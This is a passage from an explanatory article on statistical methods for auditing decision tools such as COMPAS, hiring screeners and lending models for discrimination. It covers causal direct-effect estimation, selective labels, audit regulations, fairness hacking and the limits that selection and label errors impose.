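A name is also a weak signal of race, and it can suggest social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists earlier name-based audits with conflicting results. In one, advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, while in another, hiring and salary recommendations favored White female names. Such conflicts can arise from differences in prompts, tasks and language models, but not from outcome models.

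### Querying the predictor

An auditor who can submit any inputs to a predictor $f$ can compute the gap $f(1,m,x)-f(0,m,x)$ for every value of the mediator $m$ and the baseline variables $x$. The direct effect is a weighted average of these gaps, and only the weights are uncertain.

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values it averages, so the auditor can bound the direct effect without estimating the weights. If a predictor never scores a woman more than 2 points below a man with the same other inputs, its average direct effect can't be below −2 points. The bound is less useful when the gaps differ in sign, as with the predictor that scored women 10 points lower with a certificate and 10 points higher without one. In that case, the auditor has to find out how common certificates are.

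*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* tests on held-out data whether a predictor meets its fairness constraints. One constraint requires the trait's effect on the prediction along acceptable paths to equal its effect on the recorded outcome. An auditor again has to estimate the effect on the recorded outcome from records. All these estimates assume no hidden confounding.

### What the COMPAS estimates measure

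COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that US courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The news organization ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 11,000 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and records of whether they reoffended within two years. The vendor, Northpointe, keeps its model secret.

Nabi and Shpitser analyzed the Black and White defendants in these data, treating prior convictions as an acceptable mediator and age and gender as baseline variables. Using BART as the outcome model, they estimated that the direct effect of race on reoffending was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that the odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if White defendants had been Black but had the same prior convictions.

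This estimate describes the reoffending records, not COMPAS. It covers every path from race to recorded reoffending except the one through prior convictions, so it could include the effects of poverty or heavier policing. Limiting the direct effect to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced the accuracy of the paper's own predictions from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model instead reduced it to 64.0%.

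To audit COMPAS itself, they trained a second BART model to imitate its scores, which they had divided into high and low. They left race out because Northpointe's model doesn't use it. They reported a direct effect of 2.1 and concluded that Northpointe's model was probably "severely discriminatory".

However, 2.1 can't be the direct effect of race on the imitation's predictions. The imitation $f(m,x)$ depends only on prior convictions, age and gender, so the mediation formula gives

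$$\sum_{x,m}\big[f(m,x)-f(m,x)\big]\,p(m\mid A=0,x)\,p(x)=0$$

The formula compares two identical averages, so the odds ratio is exactly 1, no matter how poor the imitation is or how prior convictions are distributed.

Nabi and Shpitser obtained 2.1 from a statistical model with a single restriction, which is that the outcome's average given prior convictions, age and gender equals the imitation:

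$$f(m,x)=\sum_a P(Y=1\mid a,m,x)\,P(a\mid m,x)$$

This restriction determines the average over both races but not the gap between them. Suppose the imitation gives a 50% chance of a high score to defendants with a certain record, half of whom are Black. The restriction holds if 50% of each race score high, but it also holds if 59% of the Black defendants and 41% of the White defendants do, which is an odds ratio of 2.1.

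The estimate must therefore reflect racial differences in the data among people with the same three characteristics. If the outcome is the actual COMPAS score, those differences probably come from the tool's other inputs, since it uses up to 137 features, including family history and social status. Suppose COMPAS gave a high score to exactly those defendants who had a relative with a criminal record, and that among defendants with otherwise similar records, 59% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants had such a relative. The odds ratio would be 2.1 even though COMPAS did not use race. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether family history is an acceptable reason for a high score, and an auditor would need the missing inputs to separate the effect of family history from the rest of the racial difference.

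The paper also describes the value 2.1 as a ratio of the odds of recidivism. If the outcome is reoffending, that ratio doesn't measure how COMPAS treats anyone. Similarly, in the constrained-training simulation, an effect in the recorded outcomes looked like an effect in the predictor.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Many fairness measures compare error rates between groups, such as how often a tool wrongly labels people as high risk. To compute them, the auditor needs to know what would have happened to each person, but earlier decisions may have changed the outcome or kept it out of the records.

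*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts which students would fail an exam without tutoring. Only boys can attend the tutoring, and everyone who attends passes. A perfect model will seem to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it correctly flagged were tutored and passed.

They propose measuring errors against $Y^0$, the outcome without intervention. If $\hat Y$ is 1 for people the tool flags, the share of truly high-risk people it flags is

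$$E[\hat Y\mid Y^0=1]=\frac{E[\hat Y\,\mu_0(X)]}{E[\mu_0(X)]}$$

where $\mu_0(X)$ is the chance of a bad outcome without intervention. An auditor could plug in an outcome model $\hat\mu_0$ fitted to people who got no intervention. Coston and colleagues instead use the doubly robust version, which corrects $\hat\mu_0$ with the weighted residuals of those people.

In their simulation of 100,000 people, two groups had the same risk without intervention, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other got an intervention that cut the risk by 90%. They then adjusted the risk scores by a standard method that equalizes error rates in the observed outcomes. The table gives the miss rate, which is one minus the average score among people with a bad outcome:

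| | Often treated | Seldom treated |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed outcomes, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without intervention, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes without intervention, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The scores were equally good for both groups until the adjustment. After it, they would pass an ordinary audit, but they missed more high-risk people in the group that had already received less help.

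Coston and colleagues also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When measured against observed outcomes, a conventional risk model looked better than one that predicts the risk if no investigation takes place, but the doubly robust evaluation reversed that ranking. Social workers' later decisions support the reversal. At the current rate of investigation, the conventional model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, compared with 27% for the other model.

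The evaluation needs an outcome model, a propensity score and data on everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome. Both models had the correct form in the simulation, so the simulation didn't test how well the method works when a model is misspecified.

In lending, outcomes are missing for rejected applicants because they have no loan to repay. This is the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two ways to proceed: measuring disparity only among accepted applicants, or filling in the missing outcomes with a model.

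Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, compared these approaches using 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults so that every outcome was known. Evaluating only funded applicants understated the disparities between applicants from disadvantaged areas and others. Filling in the outcomes worked better, but the simulation favored this method because random forests both generated the defaults and served as the outcome model. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the outcome model is exactly right.

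An error in the outcome model can substantially change an audit's result. Suppose a bank funds 300 of a group's 1,000 applicants, and 285 of them repay. If half of the 700 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the bank turned away 350 of 635 creditworthy people, or 55%. If the outcome model puts the repayment rate among rejected applicants at 30%, the estimate is 42%, and if it puts the rate at 70%, the estimate is 63%. Held-out data on funded loans can't show which rate is right. A doubly robust correction can't either if the bank used a strict cutoff, because nobody below the cutoff got a loan, so there are no repayment outcomes to correct the model with.

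### What audit rules ask for

The best-known US guideline, the 80% rule, compares groups' selection rates. Under this rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in the 1970s, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination, but the rule is not a legal test. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules for those audits also call for ratios of selection rates or scoring rates, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and neither these ratios nor the 80% rule requires an outcome model.

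Other rules rely on regression or leave the method open. Since 2020, Switzerland has required employers with at least 100 staff to analyze their pay for gender gaps. The government's free tool for this fits a wage regression with an indicator for gender. In the Swiss pay-gap study, a regression of that kind gave higher estimates than more flexible methods. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk and provides for conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring, but those provisions do not prescribe an effect estimate.

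Rate comparisons are easy to reproduce, but they can miss a large effect. Nabi and Shpitser give a hypothetical example of discrimination against people with criminal convictions, in which half the applicants are men. Convictions are nearly universal among the men and rare among the women:

| | Share with a conviction | Hired, with a conviction | Hired, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 99% | 6% | 20% |
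| Women | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| All applicants | 50% | 5.95% | 5.15% |

People with convictions are hired slightly more often, so the employer passes the 80% rule. But a conviction greatly reduces both men's and women's chances of being hired. Averaged over gender, the hiring rate would be 3.5% if everyone had a conviction and 12.5% if nobody did.

An auditor who used a regression to estimate this effect could be misled by choosing the model that predicts best. Men without convictions and women with them each make up only 0.5% of applicants, so errors about them hardly affect the prediction score. With 1,000 records, a model that ignores convictions predicts hiring better on average than one with a separate rate for each of the four groups, but its plug-in estimate of the effect is zero instead of −9 points.

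In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI-based screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Under US law, a practice that disadvantages a group may be defensible as a business necessity. One way to test that defense in a lawsuit is to look for an equally accurate alternative with a smaller disparity.

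Coston and colleagues (2021) ran such a search for COMPAS, considering logistic regressions on age and number of prior offenses whose prediction loss was within 1% of the tool's. Among these models, the gap in average predicted risk between Black and White defendants ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in disparity. The range doesn't measure uncertainty about a causal effect, because the models are predictors and the gap is a difference in their average predictions.

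### How much the analyst's choices matter

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) varied design decisions throughout an analysis to see how much its fairness result would change. The analysis used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. Nine decisions, such as which variables to exclude and which algorithm to use, gave 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they computed the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate. It is 0 for a perfectly fair model and 1 for a completely unfair one.

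The results covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy. How the analyst split the data into training and test sets accounted for 38% of the variation, and its interaction with the cutoff for a positive prediction accounted for another 31%. The choice among four algorithms mattered much less, and it ranked among the ten most important effects only in combination with other decisions.

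They then kept each model fixed and changed only the evaluation, in 28 ways. The auditor could compare racial groups separately or merge all minorities into one group, could leave some groups out, and could test on a subset such as a single county. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 under the main evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

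Some of this spread probably reflects very small samples. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, so its error rates could be based on only a few people, and the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups. But a company could still pick the evaluation that gives it a good result.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes related ways to mislead, such as adding sensitive attributes to the analysis or removing them, and reporting only the fairness measures that a system passes. It uses the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS to illustrate how much an audit's result depends on the measure, without accusing either side of hacking.

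Simson and colleagues varied the predictor under audit and how they scored it, and fairness hacking involves the choice of attributes and measures. None of these choices concerns an outcome model used to estimate an effect. The Swiss pay-gap study is better evidence on outcome models because one of its steps changed only the form of the wage model.

### Making an audit harder to fool

An auditor working from past decisions shouldn't rely on the outcome model that the company trained. In the earlier hiring example, women's chances are 10 points lower than those of equally qualified men. If a penalty has shrunk the gender coefficient in the company's model to −3 points, a plug-in audit with that model will report a gap of 3 points. The weighting estimator still gives the correct gap of 10 because it uses the recorded decisions and a model of who has a certificate. The auditor should fit that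 certificate model independently. A cross-fitted triply robust estimate can add an outcome model without depending entirely on it.

As with any estimate that depends on a selected model, the auditor should also fix the selection rule in advance and publish the estimate and interval under every candidate model. In an audit, the rule needs to cover the choice of effect, groups and records as well as the choice of model. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and reported later additions separately.

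Computing time rarely justifies reporting only one model. Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis of which decisions mattered, using only a random 1% of the combinations, and the importance scores had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set.

Auditors can also test their method by planting a disparity of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to their triage rankings. Their audit estimated a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller difference ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the audit could easily have missed a real effect of that size. An auditor of past decisions could keep the real applicants, simulate decisions with a known direct effect, and run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of outcome model. If the procedure recovers only 3 points of a planted 10-point effect, a finding of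 no discrimination is weak evidence that there was none.

### Limits that no estimator removes

An auditor has to decide which causal paths are unfair, and can't determine that from data. In the hiring example, the gap is 10 points if the certificate is a legitimate requirement and 19 points if it isn't. Nabi and Shpitser, "for illustration", counted prior convictions as a fair basis for predicting recidivism. Someone who believes that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would count part of the path through convictions as unfair and get a different answer from the same records.

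The people in the records may also be a selected group, as in the data on law school students that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. Many causal fairness methods, including Nabi and Shpitser's, assume that if the men in such data had been born female, they would on average have looked like the women in the data. This assumption fails if being born female would have put some of those men off applying. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, even if the assumption holds in the general population, it holds in the selected data only if a change of sex would multiply every person's chance of being included by the same factor.

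Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women, but men apply if their ability is above 50 and women only if theirs is above 70. The average is then 75 among male applicants and 85 among female applicants. If assessors take 10 points off every woman's score, the average scores are equal and the audit finds no bias. No choice of outcome model fixes this unless the records include a separate measure of ability. The COMPAS data also have a selection problem, because they leave out defendants who remained in jail.

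Errors in the recorded outcomes can be just as damaging. A new arrest or conviction is only a proxy for a new offense, as a performance review is for performance. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for three problems in 14 standard fairness datasets: poor proxies for the outcome, selected samples, and decision-maker policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

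A fairness audit can be tested by calculating the worst disparity compatible with a given amount of error in the data. For a predictor trained on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough for the worst case to reach the maximum possible disparity, because the errors could all fall in one group. If a group makes up 10% of the records, wrong labels on 5% of all records could affect half of that group. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, and an auditor who knows something about them can calculate narrower bounds.

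Fairness measures that depend on outcomes were the least reliable. Comparisons of selection rates were the most reliable because they don't use outcomes, but they can't separate discrimination from other reasons for a gap between groups. To do that, an auditor needs data on the confounders, and no estimator can make up for a confounder missing from the employer's records.
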